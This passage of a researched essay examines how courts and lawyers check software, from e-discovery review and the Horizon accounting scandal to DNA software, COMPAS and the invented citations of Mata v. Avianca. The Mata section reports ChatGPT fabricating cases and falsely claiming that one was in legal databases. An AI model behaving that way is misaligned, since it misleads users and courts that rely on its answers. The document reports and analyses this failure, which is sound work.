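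MSL's lawyers would label a random sample of 2,399 emails, add others found with both sides' keywords, and then run seven rounds of training with at least 500 documents each. At the end they would read 2,399 of the discarded documents. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every document it labeled except those protected by legal privilege, including documents it considered irrelevant.

MSL also wanted to stop after the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, which it expected to cost $200,000 at $5 each. Peck called this "a pig in a poke" and held that the cutoff could not be set until the statistics were available. The plaintiffs objected that the protocol did not specify how many relevant emails in the discard sample would count as failure. Peck answered that it depended on the emails, since one "smoking gun" might mean retraining the software, while several repetitive messages might not matter.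 He had a point, because recall gives a smoking gun and a routine memo equal weight, but his answer did not give the plaintiffs a threshold for failure. In *Plaintiff Objections* (2013), they claimed that TREC had already established reliability standards. e-Discovery Team, a practitioner's blog, flatly denied this.

Peck also refused to apply the rules on expert evidence that govern software offered as proof at trial. He reasoned that an email's admissibility depends on the email itself, not on how someone found it. Butler Snow's *2012* (2012) reports that a district judge upheld his rulings that April.

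By 2015 Peck considered it settled that courts would let a party use technology-assisted review on its own documents. In *Hyles v. City of New York*, Peck (2016) ruled that an opponent could not insist on it. Pauline Hyles, a city employee suing for discrimination, wanted the city to use the method. The city preferred keywords because of the cost and because it doubted that the two sides could agree on how to train the software. Peck agreed with Hyles that technology-assisted review was the better method, but held that the party with the documents chooses how to search them and that the result need only be reasonable and proportionate. If Hyles could later show that the search was deficient, the city might have to redo it.

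### Why lawyers learned to check

A psychologist who bought a poor computer report had no opponent with an interest in exposing it, but in litigation the other side pays people to find fault. They can do this without knowing how the vendor's software works, because anyone who understands the case can read an email the software discarded and decide whether it is relevant. Peck wrote that he might care less about the science inside a vendor's "black box" than about whether it produced high recall and precision.

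Money mattered as well. At MSL's $5 a document, reading three million emails would cost $15 million.

Most lawyers never had to learn the statistics, because a small group of specialists did. Grossman practiced law, helped run the TREC track and published with a computer scientist. Peck and two other magistrate judges commented on a draft of the 2011 article, and Peck then cited it in *Da Silva Moore*. He had endorsed predictive coding in a trade magazine before the case reached him, and he joked to MSL's lawyers that they must have thought they had died and gone to heaven. A group this small can spread a good method quickly, but its members may be too close to be one another's best critics.

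### Secrecy, vendors and statistics

Many lawyers dislike showing an opponent documents that they have labeled irrelevant. EDRM's *A Case Where TAR Wasn’t Required May Be the Best Case* (2022) quotes the complaint that involving opponents in this way discourages parties from using the technology. Peck answered such objections in 2012 by saying that openness makes opponents and judges more comfortable, and that lawyers need to disclose only their labels, not their reasons. In 2016 he added that continuous active learning removes disputes about the training sample. But an opponent who no longer sees the training documents cannot spot labels that trained the software incorrectly, so more of the errors must be found by checking a sample of the discarded documents.

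Lawyers also depend on vendors. Grossman told ComplexDiscovery that after 2011 vendors "started slapping TAR labels on everything" (TAR stands for technology-assisted review). The discard sample is a partial remedy because it works on any product. But if the vendor also draws the sample and does the arithmetic, the lawyer is still relying on the vendor to be accurate.

Few lawyers can do that arithmetic, whatever their duty of technology competence may require. In *Da Silva Moore*, the two sides' vendors spoke in court without taking an oath, and Peck found this so helpful that he recommended it to others. One person on each side who can do the arithmetic is probably enough, but in a small case, a party that cannot afford an expert gets little from its right to object.

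### Generative AI review

Some lawyers now write a prompt describing the documents they need and have a language model decide whether each document is relevant. Checking a sample of the discarded documents works just as well for testing the model's decisions. Courts have had to decide whether the opposing side may see the results.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, users accused the company of overcharging Premium subscribers. LinkedIn applied 25 negotiated search terms and then used a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR, to review the remaining documents, according to DISCO and ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR*. Epiq's *AI and the Law* reports that the plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates, the document error rate and data on the human reviewers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on June 30, 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Court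 Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that the court treated the tool as a form of technology-assisted review and would not order LinkedIn to disclose validation figures unless the plaintiffs identified a specific deficiency in what they had received. The order sets no precedent, but Peck, by then retired from the bench, called it the first federal decision to accept generative AI in this role.

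LinkedIn's people checked samples of the tool's decisions, and New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) credits that process, more than the tool, with making the review defensible. The plaintiffs, though, much like Blair and Maron's lawyers, could only look at the documents they had and guess about the rest. Opponents can sometimes find a gap another way, but only if someone already has a clue about what is missing. In *Hyles*, Peck said he would allow a search of a personnel officer's email if the plaintiff's own mailbox contained a complaint she had allegedly sent to that officer.

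The court also let LinkedIn use search terms to discard documents before running the AI tool. A sample of the documents discarded after that step cannot show what the search terms removed, and the loss can be large. At TREC in 2009, ZL Technologies answered one request twice. Its recall was 17.5% when it searched the whole collection and 2.9% when it first narrowed the search to certain people's mailboxes.

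Other parties have obtained more. In June 2025, in litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, a court let Uber review samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity and dispute their lawyers' decisions about what was relevant, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*. Two days after the LinkedIn ruling, another court in the same district ordered a party to produce a sample, according to Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer*.

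Law360's *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools* advises parties who want error figures to put that requirement in the search protocol before discovery begins. The parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems* did so in July 2026. Their agreement sets out its own validation calculations for generative AI. If a party uses AI to decide which documents to produce, it must disclose its prompts. Kelly Twigger, who reviews such rulings on a podcast, had not seen a protocol like it and could not work out why both sides had signed it.

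## Courts and software evidence: the Post Office prosecutions, DNA software and risk scores

In a dispute over documents, the opposing lawyers can read the emails that the software selected and judge them. Nobody can check a computed cash balance, a DNA statistic or a risk score just by reading it, and any of these can help send a person to prison. Peck had exempted document-search software from the rules on expert evidence, but in these cases the software's output is itself the evidence.

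### Horizon and the missing money

The state-owned British Post Office runs most of its branches through subpostmasters, who are self-employed and work under contract. From 1999 it installed Horizon, an accounting system built by ICL, a Fujitsu company. Staff entered every sale, bill payment and pension payout at the counter, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock. If the count came to less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to pay the shortfall.

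Horizon could create a shortfall by itself. In a fault later named after the Scottish village of Dalmellington, a branch recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash, but the screen did not clear, and each further press of Enter recorded the £8,000 again. Horizon counted four deliveries, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

Some subpostmasters paid such sums out of their savings. Others falsely declared that their accounts balanced, because otherwise they could not go on trading, and this exposed them to a charge of false accounting. The Post Office had its own investigators and lawyers and brought private prosecutions. It often charged subpostmasters with theft, then dropped that charge in return for a guilty plea to false accounting. In those cases, no court examined Horizon. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.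 The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

### The presumption that a computer works

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. This rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, was not very demanding. In *R v Shephard* the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's computerized tills had been working properly.

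In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It considered the rule a growing burden as computers became more complex, and it accepted the view that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000. That left an older common law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

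The presumption that a computer was working correctly is more reasonable for a simple device like a traffic light than for an accounting system, because a large program can process thousands of transactions correctly and still fail on one rare sequence of keystrokes. Subpostmasters were allowed to rebut the presumption, but the evidence they needed was in Fujitsu's records of known errors, which they could not see and mostly did not know about.

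In December 2019 the High Court ruled on Horizon's reliability in a lawsuit brought by 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates. Mr Justice Fraser found that the original system, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust" and that its successor still had a significant number of bugs. Bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. Fujitsu's staff could also change those accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied.

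The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 and criticized the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon or disclose its problems. But appeals were slow, and by January 2024 courts had overturned fewer than 100 convictions. In May 2024 Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed most of the others in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. Scotland passed its own law. The Westminster act left out prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions. With the Post Office's support, the department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefit fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Reviews of those cases were still running in late July 2026.

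None of this changed the presumption. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists had proposed a two-stage replacement. A party relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known faults and audits. If these raised doubts, the party would have to prove that the record was reliable. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked the public for evidence on reform. It suggested limiting any change to material that software generates, which would exclude photographs or text messages that a device merely stores. No new law appears to have followed by late 2026.

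### How software weighs a DNA mixture

Forensic laboratories examine about 20 places on the genome where a short sequence repeats, and count the repeats. Everyone has two such numbers at each place, one from each parent. A sample from a gun or a door handle may contain DNA from several people, in such small amounts that some numbers fail to appear and false ones turn up. Analysts used to interpret these mixtures by eye. Many laboratories now use software, in roughly these steps:

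1. A machine copies the DNA and produces a graph with a peak for each number it detects. Taller peaks usually mean more DNA.
2. An analyst estimates how many people contributed.
3. The program goes through the combinations of people's numbers that could have produced the graph. For each one it calculates how probable the observed peaks would be, allowing for missing and false peaks.
4. It combines these results under two hypotheses: that the suspect is one of the contributors, and that an unrelated stranger is there instead.
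5. It divides the first probability by the second. The answer is the *likelihood ratio*.

Suppose a mixture has four peaks at one place, and the victim's DNA explains two of them. The other two are 15 and 17, and the suspect has the same pair. If 15 makes up 10% of the copies in the population and 17 makes up 20%, then 2 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 4%, of strangers also have that pair. The peaks are therefore 25 times as probable if the suspect contributed than if a stranger did. Ten places with a ratio of 25 each would give a combined ratio of about 95 trillion.

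That ratio is not the probability that the DNA is the suspect's, or that the suspect is guilty. Both also depend on the other evidence. The example also leaves out missing peaks. When peaks may be missing, the result depends on the program's assumptions about how often that happens, and two programs can disagree. In a 2016 murder case in northern New York, a program called STRmix linked Oral Nicholas Hillary to material from under the victim's fingernail, while another, TrueAllele, gave an inconclusive result. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the program for its own use, and later acquitted Hillary.

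A laboratory can test DNA software by mixing DNA from known people and counting how often the program gives a high likelihood ratio to someone whose DNA is not in the mixture. It cannot check the ratio for a crime sample directly, because nobody can observe the true value. In 2016 President Obama's council of science advisers concluded that such studies supported the leading programs for mixtures of up to three people, if the smallest contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA. Casework often involves harder samples. In 2021 a draft review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology found too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliably DNA mixtures are interpreted.

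### Disputes over source code

New York City's medical examiner wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and from 2011 used it in about 1,350 cases. The office refused to give defendants the source code, and judges generally accepted the refusal. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the office to give the code to lawyers for Kevin Johnson, a defendant charged with possessing guns.

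The defense expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that dropped data from the calculation under certain conditions without any notice to the user. The office had not mentioned the function in its published descriptions of FST. Adams seriously doubted that the program was correct, while the office said that the change was minor. In 2017, after the city had moved to STRmix, Caproni let the news organization ProPublica publish the code.

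Bert Green, who worked on the 1986 guidelines for psychological test software, had doubted that reviewers would learn much from source code. The FST case partly contradicts him, because Adams found a function in the code that the maker had left out of its account of the software. But reading the code could not establish how many of the 1,350 results were wrong. That would have required testing the software on known mixtures, with and without the hidden function.

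In 2015 a California appeals court refused to order the release of TrueAllele's DNA-analysis code to Martell Chubbs, whom prosecutors had accused of a 1977 murder. The court accepted that the code was a trade secret and held that Chubbs had not shown why he needed it, which is hard to do without seeing the code.

New Jersey's appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett*, decided in February 2021. Cybergenetics, which sells TrueAllele, had offered to let Corey Pickett's expert read its 170,000 lines of code under supervision, taking notes by hand and accepting liability of $1 million if anything leaked. At the reading speed the company estimated, this would have taken eight and a half years. The court ordered the code released under a protective order, so that the defense could examine the program before the trial judge decided whether it was reliable enough to use. The judges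 had reason to take coding errors seriously, since errors had been found in FST and in STRmix, where one had affected the ratios in 60 Australian cases.

### A secret risk score with written warnings

American courts have been less strict about software used at sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a questionnaire and criminal records to estimate how likely a person is to offend again. The scores put him at high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company kept the formula secret.

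In *State v. Loomis*, decided in July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the scores as long as they did not determine the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the program. It also required presentence reports to carry written warnings that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that no one had completed a validation study on Wisconsin offenders, and that some studies had raised questions about whether the program overstates the risk of minority offenders.

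These warnings are sensible, but a judge can't learn from them how often the score is wrong, and so has no way of knowing whether to ignore it or follow it a bit less closely. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case, and pointed out that the court had turned down the company's request to file a brief.

Outsiders tested COMPAS without having its formula. In May 2016 ProPublica matched the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county with their later criminal records. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. The company replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups reoffend at different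 overall rates, and courts would have to decide which kind of error matters more. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS, which was correct about 65% of the time.

### Access, money or knowledge

Seema Misra's trial suggests that courts mainly lacked access to records of the software's faults. In 2010 the Post Office prosecuted her for stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. She had a barrister and a computing expert, Charles McLachlan, who asked for Fujitsu's log of known errors and did not get it. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution. Shortly before the trial, Fujitsu had told Post Office staff about a bug affecting the accounts of about 60 branches, but nobody told the defense. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she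 was pregnant. In the Bates lawsuit, by contrast, the claimants' expert worked through thousands of entries in the same log, and the claimants built their case against Horizon largely from those entries.

In both cases, the record of errors mattered, not the source code. ProPublica likewise needed only scores and outcomes to test COMPAS. Courts that argue about whether source code is a trade secret may be focusing on the less useful evidence.

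But access cost money. When the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, over a shortfall of about £25,000, he could not afford a lawyer and represented himself. In January 2007 the judge ruled that Horizon had been working properly, and costs of about £321,000 bankrupted Castleton. The 555 claimants in the Bates case succeeded with money from a commercial funder, but most of their £57.75 million settlement went on costs, leaving them about £12 million to share. Public defenders represented Johnson in New York. Defendants in ordinary cases rarely have that much help, and it would not make sense to spend millions investigating a shortfall of £25,000.

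The best-known evidence on what judges know about science is a survey of 400 American state trial judges, published by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues in 2001. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court had made federal judges gatekeepers for scientific evidence, and many states followed. Among other things, a judge should ask whether a test could show a theory to be false (*falsifiability*) and how often a method gives wrong results (its *error rate*). Nearly all the judges surveyed supported the gatekeeping role, but only 6% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability when asked to explain it, and only 4% did so for error rates. Most did well on peer review and general acceptance, which are easier to judge without understanding the science.

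The survey is 25 years old, and a judge who gives a poor definition in an interview may still notice when a witness offers no error rate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the US federal courts, describes a case in which the court tested the software itself. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York trust dispute, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation. The court asked Copilot the same question repeatedly, got a different figure each time, and found no evidence that the tool was reliable.

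Misra's expert knew what to ask for, so knowledge alone would not have saved her. But the courts' lack of it helps to explain why they did not insist that he get what he asked for. A judge who regards an error log as central to a program's reliability is less likely to let a trial go ahead without one. In the Horizon cases, getting the access that exposed the faults took money, but a court that understood the issue could have ordered the disclosure years earlier and much more cheaply.

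### Proposed Rule 707

American law has a gap somewhat like the British presumption. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires whoever calls an expert to show that the expert's methods are more likely than not reliable, including any program the expert relies on. But the rule does not clearly apply when a police officer who only ran the program reports its output. If it does not apply, the party need only authenticate the output, which takes just enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is.

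The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of *United States v. Gafford*, decided in 2025. A woman had put an Apple AirTag in an envelope and tracked it to the home of a man whom prosecutors accused of stealing mail. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had tried it once by mailing it to her brother. An appeals court accepted this as a sufficient foundation for the tracking evidence.

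The committee agreed in November 2024 to draft a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) gives a program's conclusions about DNA samples as an example of evidence the rule might cover. In May 2025 the committee's chair recommended publishing the draft for comment (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2025), and it was published that August. Proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The party would then have to meet Rule 702's four requirements, which are that the evidence helps the jury, rests on sufficient data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

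Under the draft's explanatory note, courts should usually exclude the output of programs that nobody can explain, though a party could overcome this with validation studies showing a low error rate.

Of the 59 comments on the rule, 3 supported it as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The committee's agenda papers summarize the comments.

| Who commented | Position | Main argument or request |
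|---|---|---|
| Federal Public Defender | For | Police witnesses already present software output that they cannot explain |
| American Civil Liberties Union | For, with a change | Always require an expert, since nobody can cross-examine a document |
| Innocence Project | Welcomed the effort, wanted major changes | Require an expert and independent testing on the relevant population |
| National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers | Critical | The rule encourages parties to do without experts and needs disclosure provisions |
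| American Association for Justice (plaintiffs' lawyers) | Against | "Machine-generated" could cover every appliance and phone |
| Lawyers for Civil Justice (mainly corporate defendants) | Against | The text is too permissive, and an expert should be the default |
| Federal Magistrate Judges Association | Wait | See first what problems arise in practice |
| Department of Justice | Against | Existing rules suffice, and no one has shown a need |

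Criminal defense lawyers agreed that unexplained software output is a problem, but some feared that a rule for software evidence offered without an expert would invite more of it. Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who first suggested the rule, replied that courts can already admit such evidence, and that the rule would add a hurdle where there is now almost none. Maura Grossman, the lawyer who had tested document-search software, and Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, also supported the rule. They argued that with early disclosure and pretrial motions, courts would not need to hold a full hearing in every case.

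Plaintiffs' lawyers worried about cost, and several feared having to prove the reliability of fetal heart monitors, truck logs or spreadsheets before a jury could see the evidence. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, answered repeatedly that the rule covered only output equivalent to an expert's opinion. The text did say that, but the Justice Department showed that the boundary is not so clear. Appeals courts have consistently let lay witnesses present data extracted from phones with the tool Cellebrite, yet some of the rule's supporters thought the rule would apply to that data.

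The department also argued that courts already deal with machine output effectively. *United States v. Gogic* gives this some support, since the judge excluded decrypted chat messages because prosecutors could not show how European police had produced them. Capra considered it risky to rely on authentication, because its standard is low and does not require the contents to be reliable. He also argued that Rule 403, which lets judges exclude unfairly prejudicial evidence, is no substitute, since judges applying it must assume that the evidence is true. As for how common the problem is, one witness told the committee they had found no case in which a party had offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). Criminal lawyers pointed instead to older software, such as facial recognition.

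The department also objected that a hearing would tend to examine the tool rather than one expert's opinion, so a single ruling could affect later cases and parties might litigate strategically. But a ruling that affects later cases could benefit defendants who can't afford their own challenge. One well-funded challenge to FST in 2011 could have helped hundreds of people.

Even so, the rule would have changed little in the cases described above. It applies only when no expert testifies, but Misra's prosecutors called a Fujitsu engineer, and an analyst usually presents DNA results. It also would not cover a risk score like Loomis's, because federal evidence rules do not apply at sentencing. The rule would help most with police tools whose output an officer presents to the jury.

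On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to send the rule forward. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, told the judiciary's Standing Committee, which met in June, that technology experts should examine a new draft in the fall. The new draft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and calls for an expert except in exceptional circumstances. Under its note, judges should also consider whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system and whether the opponent has had access to it. The draft is much closer to what Misra's lawyers needed, but it provides no money for the evaluation.

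The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether draft Rule 707 and a companion rule on deepfakes were necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The American Bar Association had already called Rule 707 redundant, as LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports. By early November the committee had adopted neither rule, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

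Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks existing rules handle most AI evidence well but sees a gap when the witness is not an expert. In his article's abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he writes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. He proposes closing the gap with hearsay law, which restricts second-hand statements.

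## Law: the duty to understand technology and the invented citations

Only a small group of lawyers learned to measure how well a document search works. For the rest, the profession relied on a general rule that lawyers should keep up with technology. Forty states had adopted this rule before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the invented citations that followed are a good test of what such a rule achieves.

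### A comment on competence

Each American state licenses its own lawyers, and its highest court usually sets their conduct rules. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary body, publishes Model Rules that bind lawyers only in states that adopt them. Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to be competent. In 2012 the ABA amended Comment 8, which explains that rule, to tell lawyers that staying up to date includes following the "benefits and risks" of relevant technology. According to LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence*, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico joined the 40 states with this duty in 2025.

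The comment doesn't define which technology is relevant or how well a lawyer must understand it, and it doesn't require an exam. Some states narrowed it. LexisNexis' *Litigation Technology Competence State Law Survey* quotes New Hampshire's view that the ABA's wording may assume more time and resources than many lawyers have. Lawyers there need only keep "reasonably abreast" of risks that are easy to determine. Under Florida's version, a lawyer may bring in a technical adviser instead.

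Courts have mostly applied the duty to basic computer skills. In 2014 a Delaware judge cited it in ruling that claiming not to understand technology does not excuse misconduct in discovery. Ohio's Supreme Court cited the duty in 2021 when it sanctioned a lawyer who had filed a draft of a brief and failed to save the final version.

A few states also made training compulsory. Florida has required three hours of approved technology courses every three years since 2017, and North Carolina has required one hour a year since 2019. In 2023 New York began requiring an hour on cybersecurity and data protection every two years. Lawyers meet these requirements by attending courses, so they can comply without showing that they can catch a tool's mistake.

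### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers that Schwartz wrote.

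Judge Kevin Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), reconstructed what happened next from the lawyers' filings and testimony. Schwartz was looking for decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy suspends the deadline. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue the point, then typed requests such as "show me more cases". ChatGPT produced case names, citations and excerpts for decisions that did not exist.

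LoDuca signed the brief on March 1, 2023, after checking it for style. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases it cited, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the brief.

On April 11 and 12 Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca got an extra week by falsely claiming to be on vacation. On April 25 he filed what he presented as copies or excerpts of all but one of the decisions. Schwartz had also prepared this filing, and several of the "decisions" came from ChatGPT. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a complaint by a passenger denied boarding on an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

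Schwartz testified that he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and could not find it. Castel could not tell whether he had searched before the first filing or the second, but either way Schwartz did not disclose the failed search. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that the case was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial databases. He did not admit using ChatGPT until May 25, three weeks after Castel had threatened LoDuca with sanctions.

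On June 22 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had come clean in March or April.

### Checking a citation

Lawyers could catch these errors without knowing how to test ChatGPT. Schwartz knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision. A lawyer who looks up every case will catch the invented ones, however often the chatbot makes them up. Comment 8 could reasonably require only this kind of competent use from every lawyer.

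Schwartz said he never imagined that ChatGPT could make up a case. If that is true, he showed the strong form of automation bias, because he trusted the chatbot even after his own search had failed. But Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup tool that shows whether a cited case exists. Other AI errors take more work to find. Someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. To learn whether a later court has overturned it, a lawyer needs a *citator*, a service that tracks what happened to each decision and usually requires a paid subscription.

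In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested how much of this checking software could do. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had an AI agent based on GPT-5 look for them. The agent caught all of the nonexistent cases and 84% of the misrepresented ones, but only 18.2% of the wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

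A lawyer choosing a research product needs somebody to have tested it. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that leading legal research tools gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time, although some vendors had advertised legal tools as "hallucination-free". Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. The tool was identified in only 34. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, Westlaw's tools in six and Lexis's in three. These counts are weak evidence of which tool is safest, because nobody knows how many lawyers used each one without incident.

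### The database of invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started a public list of such cases in April 2025. By late November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). According to Hicks, most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

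Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It leaves out fake citations that did not come from AI and most unproven allegations. It also can't include fakes that nobody noticed or that lawyers caught before filing. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

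The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Some recent decisions have probably not reached him yet, so the latest drop may be smaller than it looks. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models. Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement across eight generations of free ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1, the worst of the recent ones, invented 6.57% of its citations. But GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so better models since then could still explain the decline.

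Penalties vary widely. A court fined the lawyers for Mike Lindell, the chief executive of MyPillow, $3,000 each. In March 2026 a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge removed a lawyer from a case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Some lawyers also face professional discipline. Captain Compliance, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that one California lawyer agreed to a 30-day suspension.

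Some lawyers made matters worse after being caught, as Schwartz and LoDuca had. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal with 23 fake citations, many of which the lawyer filed after learning of the problem. He told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake ones.

Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after the parties' lawyers pointed out errors that included invented quotations. That October the judges told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks. The lawyers caught the errors because they had a reason to read the orders closely, much as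 Avianca's lawyers had with Schwartz's brief.

### Rules written after the failure

The ABA's first detailed advice on generative AI came in July 2024, thirteen months after *Mata*. Formal Opinion 512, as summarized in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), says that lawyers must know the risks of generative AI, verify its output and supervise its use. They need not become experts, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer who wants to rely on AI summaries of a large set of contracts first reads a smaller set by hand and compares the summaries with the originals. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer need not reread every contract. Lawyers use similar sampling to check document searches, but the opinion doesn't specify a sample size or how many errors are acceptable.

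Like the Model Rules, the opinion is only advice. By late 2025, judges had issued more than 100 orders of their own on AI, some banning AI-generated filings and others requiring lawyers to disclose AI use. News From The States counted at least 11 states whose court systems had AI policies or conduct rules.

The newest rules are more specific than Comment 8. Since June 15, 2026, Florida has required lawyers to certify that the decisions they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Courts there can sanction both lawyers and people who represent themselves. Texas has proposed requiring a similar statement from anyone who signs a filing, and the State Bar of California has proposed adding verification to its rule on honesty toward courts, as *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports.

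California also passed SB 574, a statute that takes effect on January 1, 2027. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) sets out its main duties. Lawyers must take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct its errors, and must keep confidential information out of AI systems. They may not file a paper containing citations that they have not personally verified. The law firm Holland & Knight reads this last duty as covering every citation, including those from a junior colleague or an old brief. Under that reading, LoDuca could not have signed after checking only the style, unless Schwartz or another responsible lawyer had verified the cases.

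The statute also bars lawyers from delegating "the practice of law" to generative AI. Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026), published while the bill was pending, asks what "delegate" means. That prohibition may prove as vague as Comment 8, but the rule on citations is easy to apply because it depends on whether a lawyer opened the case.

### Did the duty fail?

On one reading, the duty to understand technology failed. New York adopted its version in 2015, eight years before Schwartz and LoDuca filed their brief, but it did not lead either of them to find out what ChatGPT was. The publicity around *Mata* did not stop others either. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Caught Misusing AI Fuel Emerging Legal Education Sector* reports that misuse of AI in court filings, by lawyers and others, rose from 31 instances in the first quarter of 2025 to 167 in the third. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal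 judge in Texas who also teaches lawyers, said lawyers wanted more guidance than they were getting.

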